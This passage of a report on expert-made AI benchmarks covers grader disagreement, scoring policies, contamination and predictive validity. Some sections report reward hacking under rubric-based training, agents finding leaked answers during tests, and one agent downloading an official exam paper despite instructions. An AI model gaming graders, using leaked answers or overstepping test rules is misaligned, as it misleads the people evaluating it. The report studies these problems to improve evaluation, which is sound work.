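Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement (odds ratio 2.55, 95% interval 2.13 to 3.06), while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (1.01, 0.82 to 1.25). The EcoRI item suggests an explanation. If a user reports a failed digest without giving the temperature, one biologist might pass a response that lists the likely causes, while another fails it for not asking about the temperature. If the user gives every detail and the cause is still uncertain, both biologists can agree that a good response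 should admit the uncertainty.

Benchmark makers could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but this would remove a difficulty of real consultations, where patients often leave things out. The reduction would also be limited, because the three categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

The cause is also somewhat uncertain. The odds ratio of 2.55 follows directly from the percentages in the table, so it does not adjust for which criteria applied. Conversations with missing information may have had more contentious criteria. The three rates average 19.2%, which is also the disagreement rate for HealthBench's group of cases on hedging, or how a response expresses doubt. If the comparison covers only those cases, its result may not extend to other criteria, such as whether a drug dose is correct.

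### Agreement in the natural sciences

Physicians might be unusually prone to disagree, so laboratory science is a useful comparison. Chemists at AstraZeneca use an AI assistant called ChatInvent to design molecules and plan how to make them. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five researchers in AI for chemistry graded ChatInvent's answers to 30 questions on four dimensions. Five of the questions appeared twice to test whether each grader was consistent. Graders repeated their own grade 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69, so no other grader could be expected to match them every time. Five repeated questions are too few for a precise estimate, however.

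Agreement between the researchers varied greatly by dimension. Kappa was 0.63 for completeness, but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, clarity of structure and whether the assistant had stayed within its role. The researchers had notes on what each answer should include, which probably helped them agree on completeness. They had no such guidance on what the assistant's role was, and the number of answers each researcher marked as falling short of it ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30. Granqvist and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.54, but warn that pooling the dimensions inflates it.

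Experts seem to disagree more on overall ratings than on specific questions. When experts appraised papers on microbes and cancer for *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), every expert gave a different answer on 7.7% of the multiple-choice questions and 19.8% of the ratings. Among the ratings, they disagreed most on the overall case that a microbe causes cancer and on the reliability of the paper. They were judging papers rather than model responses, but the task is similar.

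Disagreement between graders can hide the effect a study is meant to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated analyses of gene activity in lung cancer. Agents with added instructions scored 0.39 points higher than agents without them, but the two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the outputs, was −0.15. Negative values can occur in small samples of similar outputs, and this one means that the ratings cannot show which analysis was better.

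At the other extreme, *ProfBench* reports a kappa of 0.91 for its scientific and business criteria. Two further specialists regraded 1,127 response-criterion pairs. Agreement is probably high partly because specialists wrote the criteria for one task at a time, and many concern whether the response states a particular fact. Reviewers also sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage. The paper gives no separate figure for chemistry or physics, so agreement could be lower in those fields.

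HealthBench's 34 criteria have to fit many different conversations, so a grader must work out what each one requires in a given case, and two graders may do this differently. Annotators in the OmniVCBench pilot agreed much better under a new rubric, which also suggests that criteria affect agreement more than the weak effects of wording within HealthBench would imply.

Vague criteria are easy to find by looking at where graders disagree. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning on patient records, five automated judges graded every run. They disagreed most on criteria that an independent expert audit had also found under-specified, such as one that gave no deadline for scaling back an antibiotic. These criteria went back to experts for revision. Vague criteria should be revised before anyone chooses a statistic to measure agreement, because a more sophisticated kappa does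 not make a criterion clearer.

The level of agreement required is partly a convention. A common standard, from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, requires 0.80 on a measure similar to kappa and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667. HealthBench's agreement, roughly 0.36, would fall below both thresholds. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, adopted both thresholds before their biomedical experts began grading, which prevents a benchmark maker from choosing a convenient standard afterwards.

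### What to do with a split verdict

Specialists will still disagree on some verdicts after the criteria have improved, and benchmark makers have three main ways to handle this. They can keep only what the specialists agree on, take the majority's verdict, or reflect the spread of verdicts in partial credit. The choice can decide whether a response passes. Suppose five biologists grade one response with the EcoRI rubric.

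| Criterion | Points | Biologists who marked it met | Unanimous verdicts only | Majority | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the temperature | 4 | 5 of 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains that heat disables the enzyme | 3 | 3 of 5 | left out | 3 | 1.8 |
| Adds a control sample | 3 | 1 of 5 | left out | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | **4 of 4 (100%)** | **7 of 10 (70%)** | **6.4 of 10 (64%)** |

If the pass threshold is 70%, the response passes under the first two policies and fails under the third. Benchmark designers face the same choice with reference answers when specialists disagree about what is correct.

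### Keeping only what specialists agree on

LifeSciBench's 90% agreement rule and HLE-Verified's separate group of uncertain items both follow this policy. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, make the best case for it, although they recommend reporting results by level of agreement instead of deleting contested items.

In their simple model, 60% of experts favour the majority answer to each question, and that answer is marked correct. Another expert with the same training would then score about 60%. On 100 such questions, this expert would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80%. Someone tossing a coin between two answers would score about 50%, so questions this contested barely distinguish experts from guessers.

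In a test by Elangovan and colleagues, five radiologists supplied the reference answers for 500 chest X-rays, and three others took the test alongside several models. The table shows accuracy at spotting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Radiologists who gave the majority answer | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
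| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The radiologists led by 5 points on the most contested X-rays and by 26 points on the unanimous ones. For an enlarged heart, their lead grew less, from 3 points to 7. Some of the growth comes from how the X-rays were selected, since those on which five radiologists agree are ones that radiologists find easy. A different set may be easy for a model, so the comparison on unanimous X-rays favours people.

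A benchmark of consensus items measures performance on settled questions. This is reasonable if a wrong answer would be dangerous and the right one is known. But such a benchmark is weak evidence of how a model handles open questions, where scientists may most want a second opinion. Keeping only consensus items also changes the mix of tasks. If HealthBench kept only unanimous verdicts in the 8,526 cases with uncertainty labels, the share with missing information would fall from 40% to about 36%.

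Unanimity also depends on the number of graders. Two physicians who each passed 77% of cases at random would agree on almost 65% of them, so two matching verdicts are weak evidence of consensus. Having a third specialist settle disputes doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a different specialist might have decided otherwise.

### Taking a majority

A majority verdict keeps every item and gives each a single grade. It works well if disagreements are mostly slips. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The majority verdict then measures whether a response meets the standard that most specialists would apply.

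A majority vote requires an odd number of graders, or at least more than two. Most disagreements in HealthBench are ties, so any tie-breaking rule would decide the result. Granqvist and colleagues resolve ties by taking the lowest score, because they hold that the most critical view should prevail. This is cautious for a drug discovery tool, but it gives the assistant a lower rating than taking the highest score would.

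Majorities also depend on who the graders are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses on eight factors after a joint training session. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30. Agreement was lowest on whether a response made its limits as an AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4.

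In interviews, the psychiatrists explained why their ratings differed. The stricter one gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. An average of 3 would represent neither view, and a majority vote would depend on which of the two the third psychiatrist was closer to. Keeping only the responses with identical ratings would be no better, since it would remove at least 92% of them on this factor.

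Jafari and colleagues may be too pessimistic in concluding that better measurement cannot resolve such disagreements. If including the reminder were a separate yes-or-no criterion, both psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response met it. They would still disagree about how many points it deserves, but that disagreement would be visible in the weights. Having more than three psychiatrists would also help, because three are too few to show how common each view is. Part of the evidence is also unclear, because the paper states that 5 is the best mark on every factor but later treats the strict psychiatrist's high marks for harm as a sign that he or she saw more harm.

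The choice of graders may matter less for ranking models than for judging individual comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts with ordinary paid raters on 2,885 general chatbot comparisons where each group was unanimous. The groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of them and named opposite winners on 9.2%, but ranked the six models identically. Jha estimates an 86% probability that a ranking of ten models would change, so the stability is partly due to the small number of models. *STABLEVAL* (2026) repeated a chatbot ranking with different subsets of the graders and found that majority voting gave the least stable order of the three methods it compared, which is another reason to prefer other methods.

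### Preserving the spread

The third policy gives a response credit in proportion to the share of graders who passed it. In the EcoRI example, the 6.4 points are also the average of the five biologists' totals. The score therefore measures how acceptable a response is to the specialists as a group, and a narrow majority earns less credit than a unanimous pass. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping all the verdicts because users can then distinguish a model that is wrong from one that sides with a minority of physicians.

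In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues scored medical image classifiers against the share of annotators who had reported a finding, instead of the majority's answer. This often changed which classifier came first, and an older one, VGG-16, took the lead on several tasks. The new rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations, though a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. The method suits these classifiers, which give a probability for each image, better than it suits written answers.

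Elangovan and colleagues doubt that partial credit solves the underlying problem. A very good response that divides experts evenly earns about half the credit, and so does a mediocre one that divides them for other reasons. Contested items therefore help little in comparing models under any scoring rule.

The votes may also fail to capture what the graders think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a grader who finds both "met" and "not met" reasonable still has to choose one. If a response blames "harsh conditions" for the failed digest, five biologists might all consider it borderline but vote "met", which would look like consensus. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting graders select every verdict they consider reasonable. In their test on toxic online comments, the automated judge chosen using the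 usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen using theirs. Nobody knows whether the difference would be as large for scientific criteria, which are often more precise than "toxic".

Some benchmark makers now keep specialists' disagreements as data. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which concerns treatment decisions in lung cancer, two oncologists independently labelled 50 cases and explained each label. The researchers left the disagreements unresolved to study how specialists' thresholds differ. They had chosen 30 of the cases because AI systems disagreed on them, so the oncologists' disagreement rate would not apply to ordinary cases.

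Benchmark makers don't have to commit to one policy if they publish every grader's verdict, as Lionetti and colleagues recommend. Users can calculate all three scores and check whether a model's lead depends on which one is used. The main obstacle is the cost of specialists' time, which limits how many can grade each case. With two graders per case, as in most of HealthBench, the share who pass a response can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which can't distinguish a narrow split from a lone dissenter.

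## Exposure to questions, sources and grading criteria

Even if specialists agreed on every verdict, a model could score well on the EcoRI item because it had access to the question, its source or the grading criteria. The model's training data may contain the item and its answer. The data may also contain the published protocol behind the item, which would let the model detect that 65 °C differs from the protocol's 37 °C. An agent with a browser may find the answer during the test. Or the developer may have trained the model on similar rubrics, so that it suggests a control sample whatever the question.

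### Test items in training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, which can easily include a public benchmark or copies of its questions on forums and study sites. The models may then reproduce answers from memory.

The best way to measure the effect is to train the same model with and without the test items, but this requires access to the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes such a comparison for a late stage of training. Removing the overlapping material substantially lowered some scores, including those on DROP, a reading test. It made no difference on a set of programming problems that the model could hardly solve either way, or on a multiple-choice test where scores were near the maximum. The comparison may overstate the effect of memorising test items, because the more than 60,000 training examples removed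 for DROP included practice questions, and losing that practice may also have lowered the score.

If the training data are secret, researchers can look for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases, and 32 scored lower on cases published after their cutoff than on the full set, with a largest drop of 3.99%. The full set includes the later cases, so the difference between old and new cases is somewhat larger. Memorised answers could explain the lower scores, but so could a lack of recent medical knowledge or harder later cases, and this comparison cannot separate these causes. Harder cases would lower most models' scores together, so 32 out of 38 is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems.

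### Source papers in training data

Specialised fields are particularly exposed to this second problem. A narrow question may be covered by only one or two papers. Benchmark makers often build their questions from those papers, and developers of domain language models train on the same literature. While facts about EcoRI appear on thousands of web pages, a fact about a newly engineered enzyme may appear in a single paper. If that paper is in a model's training data, so is the answer, even if the question is new.

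A test of knowledge can allow for exposure to sources, because a biologist who remembers a relevant paper is using her expertise. Exposure becomes a problem when the benchmark's makers claim that the model worked out the result for itself.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a model's training cutoff on its scores depends on how questions are made. They blanked out important terms in the abstracts of mathematics papers from an earlier benchmark and asked three models to fill them in. Scores were 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points lower for papers published after the models' cutoffs. On a newer collection of 400 papers, with different models, the drop was 0.7 to 2.3 points.

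Zhang and colleagues also had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 problems that needed several steps of reasoning. Eight models showed no drop in scores on these problems after their cutoffs, scoring 2.2 points higher on average (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). The researchers think the rewriting changed the material so much that models no longer recognised it.

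This does not prove that rewriting a question removes the benefit of having seen its source. The models should not have had an advantage on problems from papers published after the cutoff, so those problems were probably slightly easier, which could hide a benefit of a few points on the earlier ones. Scores on the fill-in questions may also have dropped because later abstracts use newer terms that are harder to guess.

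Models also fail to retain much of the text they are trained on. *EMBL AI LIBRARIAN* (2026), which describes a literature search tool for AI agents, includes a test on 91 LitQA2 questions whose answers are in the full text of biology papers but not in the abstracts. GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% correctly from memory, although some of the papers were probably in its training data, since all of them are available in full from a public archive.

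### Answers found during the test

An agent that can search the web can find a benchmark's questions and answers during a test, even if it hasn't memorised them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of leak on six sets of medical questions. They matched web addresses to find search results that pointed to a benchmark, compared text to find pages with a question's wording but no answer, and used an automated judge to find pages with both. On one set, the judge caught 83% of the answer leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

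Most of the tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches are fully visible. It found both the question and its answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams and appear on many websites. It did so for only 3 of 149 questions from HLE, even though these are also public. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% just after. The 19% figure is too low because steps with no provisional answer count as wrong.

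Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4%. This estimate seems to come from the HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions for which no suspicious web address came up. But the three leaked answers can explain at most two points of that four-point difference. Much of the rest may be due to differences in question difficulty.

MedMCQA allows a better estimate of how much leaked answers raised the score. The published figures imply that the agent got about 95% of the questions with leaked answers right and about 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall score of 87.3%. Turning on web search raised the score by 15 points, so most of that gain probably came from legitimate research. The 2.5-point estimate would be higher if the leaked questions were harder than average,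 or if the judge missed some leaks.

Frequent leaks can have little effect when a model's score is already high without them. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it.

Restricting an agent to scientific literature may not prevent it from finding leaked answers in a specialised field. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search selected sources such as the biomedical index PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions are made from PubMed abstracts.

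### Training on the same kind of rubric

A score can also rise without any leaked question or source. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, a model answers practice questions, an automated judge grades the answers, and training makes the habits that earned points more common. Some of these habits are useful, such as checking a calculation, but others, such as listing every possible cause, may raise the score without improving the answers.

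*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that such training raised the rubric score but made medical advice worse by physicians' criteria. The evidence for science is less clear. Training lowered scores for appropriateness, measured separately, by 11.2 points in science and 28.9 in medicine. But when two judges compared the science answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1%. Human scientists have not yet compared the answers, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate.

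Researchers can detect the problem by having a stronger judge that played no part in training grade the same responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and checks whether the gap between the two judges' scores widens. If one judge were always too generous by the same amount, the gap would stay constant. As a remedy, the paper proposes leaving out random criteria during training, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a fixed checklist.

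*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the problem by looking at criteria that a model has just begun to satisfy, according to the training judge. Three other judges check them, and the exploitation rate is

points for new credits that all three reject / points for all new credits

With a weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Typical errors were accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion and giving credit for a claim that the response only implied.

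These rates depend on three language models being right, although the models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Better judges cannot make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the stronger judge.

Training on rubrics can still produce real improvement. Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare research plans that a model wrote before and after such training. The experts preferred the later plans in 70% of comparisons, although they more often found the earlier plans clearer and more feasible. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words and used the model from step 100 of training. After about step 120, scores from the judge used in training kept rising, but scores from a stronger judge no longer rose as much.

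Useful skills and point-scoring habits can raise a benchmark score equally, so readers can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed. The risk that such habits raised the score is greatest if the same specialists, or people following the same instructions, wrote the rubrics for both training and testing.

### Defences and their costs

No single defence covers all four problems.

| Defence | What it can prevent | What it leaves open | Main cost |
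|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | learning or finding the test items | exposure to source papers; training on similar rubrics | outsiders cannot check the answers |
| Marker strings | training on marked files by accident | copies without the marker; everything else | little, but developers must cooperate |
| Dated refreshes | training on the new items and their sources | answers that appear online later; training on similar rubrics | new questions and checks each time |
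| Unpublished material | exposure to items, sources and online answers | training on similar rubrics | hard to obtain and verify |
| Restricted browsing | finding answers during the test | anything learned in training | the test no longer covers open web research |

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set deals with only one. Private questions can also leak. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so secrecy depends on the developer not keeping or using them.

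A marker string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. If a model can reproduce the code, it was probably trained on a marked file. But someone who copies a question to a study site is unlikely to copy the marker too. The exam questions that agents found online had spread through this kind of copying.

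In *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) show how regularly held exams can supply new questions. They took 321 items from the 2026 editions of six Japanese finance exams. A coding agent converted the official documents into test items, and one of the researchers checked every item against the original page. The checking took about 12 hours, or just over two minutes per item. Copyright prevents them from redistributing two of the exams, so they provide instructions for rebuilding those items from the publishers' files.

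Only 3 of the 12 models tested had a reported knowledge cutoff, and every exam took place after all three cutoffs. Of the other nine models, only Kimi K2.6 was released before the first exam, so the dates alone cannot rule out exposure for the other eight. Developers also define cutoffs differently and may use later data in the final stages of training. Exposure is still unlikely to explain which models ranked highest, because the top three were the ones with reported cutoffs.

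This method would suit a medical licensing exam, as Sugiura and colleagues suggest. It is harder to apply to research tasks, because new ones with official answers are not published every year. Specialists would have to write every task and rubric for a new edition of LifeSciBench. New editions may also be easier or harder than old ones, so benchmark makers would have to run some of the same models on both to compare scores across years.

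Unpublished material does not need to be recent. *Into the Unknown* goes furthest by using follow-up projects that nobody had carried out, so there were no results to leak. But few laboratories are willing to share unpublished material, and other scientists may be unable to check the reference answers.

Restricting web access changes what the test measures. On the 91 LitQA2 questions, web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 17.6% to 70.3%, and the specialised literature tool raised it to 78.9%. These questions are meant to test whether a model can find the right paper, so banning search would turn them into a memory test. It may be better to give every agent the same fixed collection of documents, without copies of the benchmark. Such a collection takes work to build and would not show how well an agent performs on the open web.

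Evaluators can also allow browsing and inspect the logs. Sugiura and colleagues told agents not to use answer keys and had a language model check 11,556 attempts. It found eight in which the final answer matched one shown in a search result, and these were scored zero. None of the agents had searched for an answer key. The true number may be higher, because the checking model was given only parts of long outputs.

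Logs also reveal unexpected behaviour. In an early experiment, a question's diagram was missing by mistake, so DeepSeek V4.1 Flash downloaded the official exam paper from the tax agency's website, reasoning that this was acceptable because it would use only the diagram. The final answer alone would not have shown the download.

### Secrecy and error correction

Keeping questions private helps prevent models from seeing them before they are tested, but it also makes it harder for outside specialists to find mistakes. FutureHouse, Yeadon and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues could find faulty reference answers in HLE only because they could read the questions. If all of HLE had been private, models would probably still be marked wrong for answering many of those questions correctly.

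One compromise is to divide the questions at random into a public half and a private half. Specialists can then check the public half and use its error rate to estimate that of the private half. If they find 10 wrong answers among 100 public questions, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. This estimate shows whether the private questions need another review, although it does not identify which ones are faulty.

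Comparing a model's scores on the two halves also tests for contamination, because a model that has seen the public questions should score higher on them. Small gaps are hard to detect. If a model gets about half the questions right and each half has 200 questions, the gap must reach about 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 4-point gap would take about 1,200 questions in each half, more than most expert-made benchmarks have in total. With a smaller benchmark, the absence of a significant gap is therefore weak evidence that the questions did not leak.

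Benchmark makers can also publish private questions once they have replaced them. Specialists can then correct the answers and recalculate old scores, although any errors will already have influenced earlier comparisons. While questions are still in use, a few independent specialists could review the answers under a confidentiality agreement. For an expert-made benchmark, publishing half of the questions and having the private half independently reviewed seem well worthwhile, because the difficulty filter can leave many wrong answers in the benchmark.

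### When a developer owns the benchmark

Outside checks matter even more when a company commissions a benchmark, controls access to it and reports its own models' scores. OpenAI, for example, developed LifeSciBench with Tacit Labs, whose experts were paid to write and review the tasks. Liu and colleagues thank the experts as a group because the vendor asked that they not be named. OpenAI's model GPT-Rosalind came first.

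The paper discloses that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, and advises readers to interpret the results with this in mind. It also warns that licensing, privacy, proprietary information or biological safety may limit the release of tasks and rubrics. The safety concern is reasonable, since some life-science tasks could help someone do harm. But readers have to rely more on OpenAI's account of the scores if it withholds more of the tasks and rubrics.

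OpenAI's ownership of the benchmark could favour its models even if nobody trained them on the test. The company might use similar rubrics in training, or hire the same vendor to write training material. It could also test several versions of a model and release the one with the best score, which would partly reflect luck. The paper's formal disclosures cover none of these possibilities. The models had unrestricted web access, so readers would need the search logs to know whether any found source papers or answers.

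There is no evidence that any of this happened. A developer's influence can put its own models at a disadvantage, as the difficulty filter in FrontierScience probably does. Developers can also fund work that few universities could afford, such as having hundreds of specialists write and review tasks.

How much ownership of a benchmark matters depends on the comparison. On LifeSciBench, GPT-5.5's average score was less than half a percentage point above that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a tiny advantage from ownership could explain their order. GPT-Rosalind led Gemini by about six points, which would require a much larger advantage. But because GPT-Rosalind had specialised training, readers need to know what its training included even more than they do for the other models.

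*Benchmark Contamination* argues that whoever publishes a score is best placed to disclose exposure, because exposure can depend on how the test was run. It found that no document it examined covered all five kinds of contamination. Its exact counts are uncertain, because two outside coders agreed only weakly when applying its categories (median weighted kappa 0.21). For LifeSciBench, the most useful additions would be a statement on whether OpenAI's training used similar rubrics or the same writers, and results from an independent evaluator with access to the private tasks.

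## What a score predicts about other work in the field

A laboratory wants to know how a model will do on its own work, such as finding out why a digest with a newly engineered enzyme failed. A benchmark score helps only if models that do well on the benchmark also tend to do well on other work. Psychologists call this predictive validity, which Bean and colleagues treat as one part of construct validity. The easiest aspect of predictive validity to check is whether models that do well on one expert-made test also do well on others in the same field.

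### GPQA and the subfields of chemistry

*SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten models, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 11 expert-made topic tests. Six were parts of ChemBench, a large set of chemistry questions, and five came from the health section of MMLU-Pro. The paper then ranked the same models on broader benchmarks and compared the rankings.

Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's places in two rankings of n models, and no models tie, then

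rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Suppose two tests rank five models the same way, except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models each move by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8.

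The table shows how well three broader tests matched the ChemBench rankings.

| Subfield | Questions in ChemBench test | GPQA-Diamond | Chemistry part of MMLU-Pro | MedQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 429 | 0.72 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Analytical | 152 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Inorganic | 92 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Physical | 165 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Materials science | 84 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.01 |
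| Technical (industrial) | 40 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

With ten models, a correlation of 0.72 means that a model's position typically differs by about two places between the rankings. At 0.03, it differs by about four places, as it would if the models were ranked at random. GPQA did no better on the health topics, where its correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.48.

Ten models are too few to establish that GPQA is a good guide to organic chemistry but useless for technical chemistry. By the usual approximation, GPQA's correlation with organic chemistry has a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.93, and its correlation with technical chemistry has one of about −0.6 to 0.65. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and only one of GPQA's 11 correlations does. MedQA correlated with technical chemistry as strongly as GPQA did with organic chemistry.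 Some hidden link between medical exams and technical chemistry is possible, but luck seems more likely, since Gu and colleagues calculated 55 such correlations for five existing benchmarks.

The length of a test also matters, because a short test ranks similar models partly by luck. The expected correlation between two sets of scores is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R, the reliability of a test, is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose the models' true success rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that GPQA-Diamond measures exactly the same ability as the chemistry tests. The expected correlation would still be only about 0.77 for the 429 organic questions and 0.48 for the 40 technical ones. This calculation overstates the effect, because models tend to miss the same questions,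 but some of the drop from 0.72 to 0.03 probably reflects the shorter test.

### Two benchmarks for materials science

Gu and colleagues also compared ChemBench's materials questions with MatSci-NLP, a set of 9,466 expert-made classification questions about materials. The rank correlation was only 0.31, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the true value could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. They suggest that the two tests may cover different knowledge or kinds of reasoning because materials science is exceptionally broad. This is plausible, but the difference in format and the small number of ChemBench questions could also have lowered the correlation.

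Whatever its cause, the disagreement between the two benchmarks matters to someone choosing among these ten models. Gu and colleagues also report Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models two tests rank in the same order. Its value was 0.22, which means that, ignoring ties, the benchmarks ranked about 61% of pairs in the same order. For the other roughly 39%, the higher-scoring model depended on which benchmark was used.

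Narrower tests predicted model rankings better. SciCustom searches about two million existing questions and answers for those that match a requested topic, selects up to 100, and uses a language model to turn them into multiple-choice questions. Its rankings correlated with those from the expert-made tests at 0.42 to 0.89. The correlation was higher than for any existing benchmark in the comparison on 10 of the 11 topics, and SciCustom ranked the same model first as the expert-made test on eight. Yet three master's students judged only 70% of a sample of its chemistry questions relevant to the topic, so a test may predict a ranking fairly well even when some of its questions are off topic. Gu and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing questions on these same 11 topics, so the method may do less well on new topics.

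### What a lead of 7.6 points supports

The choice of tasks can also affect which model comes first on a single benchmark. In Terminal-Bench-Science, with its 70 workflows from scientists' own research, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 30.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 21.4%. If p is the success rate and n the number of tasks, the standard error, or typical error from the choice of tasks, is

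standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 70) = 5.5 percentage points

With a standard error of 5.5 points, a 95% interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from about 19% to 41%. Each model made three attempts at every task, which reduces the error a little. If a model always solved or always failed each task, the extra attempts would add nothing and the standard error would stay at 5.5 points. If all tasks were equally hard, the 210 attempts would be as good as 210 tasks and the standard error would fall to 3.2 points. Real tasks differ a lot in difficulty, so the true standard error is between these two values.

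If the two scores are treated as independent, the 7.6-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol has a standard error of about 7.4 points, so it is weak evidence that Claude Opus 5 would also lead on another 70 tasks of the same kind. The order of the next two models is even weaker evidence, because they are only two successful attempts apart. But Claude Opus 5's 19.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.5%, is about three standard errors and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

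Comparing two models task by task gives a better answer because both attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't help show which is better. In every row of the invented results below, model A solves 21 of 70 tasks and model B solves 16, with one attempt per task. The last column gives the chance of a gap at least this large if neither model were really better.

| Solved by both | Only by A | Only by B | Standard error of the gap | Chance of such a gap |
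|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 7.4 points | 44% |
| 14 | 7 | 2 | 4.2 points | 18% |
| 16 | 5 | 0 | 3.1 points | 6% |

The overall scores are the same in every row, but the evidence that A is better is much stronger when A solves every task that B solves and a few more. Benchmark makers should therefore publish results for each task, which take up little space and let readers make this comparison themselves.

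### More questions do not widen the coverage

These calculations treat the tasks as a random sample of the work that interests the reader. Adding tasks reduces sampling error but does not help predict performance on work the benchmark leaves out. A set of 1,000 items like the EcoRI one would measure a model's ability to troubleshoot DNA digests to within about three points, but it would not show whether the model can rescue a dying cell culture.

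Terminal-Bench-Science has too few tasks in its smaller fields to estimate a model's success rate reliably or to cover the range of work in those fields. It has four tasks in materials science, and a model with a true success rate of 30% on such tasks would fail all four 24% of the time. Even a perfect score would be little help to someone who makes polymers if none of the four tasks involved polymers.

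*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) argues that a finite set of tasks, chosen in a particular context, cannot represent a general ability such as language understanding. It compares benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. The argument is convincing for abilities that broad. A benchmark for one kind of laboratory task can come much closer to covering its subject, but its score supports a much narrower claim.

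### Models against chemists and biologists

ChemBench is best known for comparing models with people. Adrian Mirza and colleagues, who built it, gave a subset of the questions to 19 chemists with various specialities and let them use tools such as web search for some of them. On average, the best models outscored the best of these chemists.

Nineteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession. Chemists also specialise, so a test of the whole subject includes many questions that each of them would normally pass to a colleague. Models are not limited to one specialty, which makes them useful for looking things up, but average scores do not show that they beat an organic chemist at organic chemistry.

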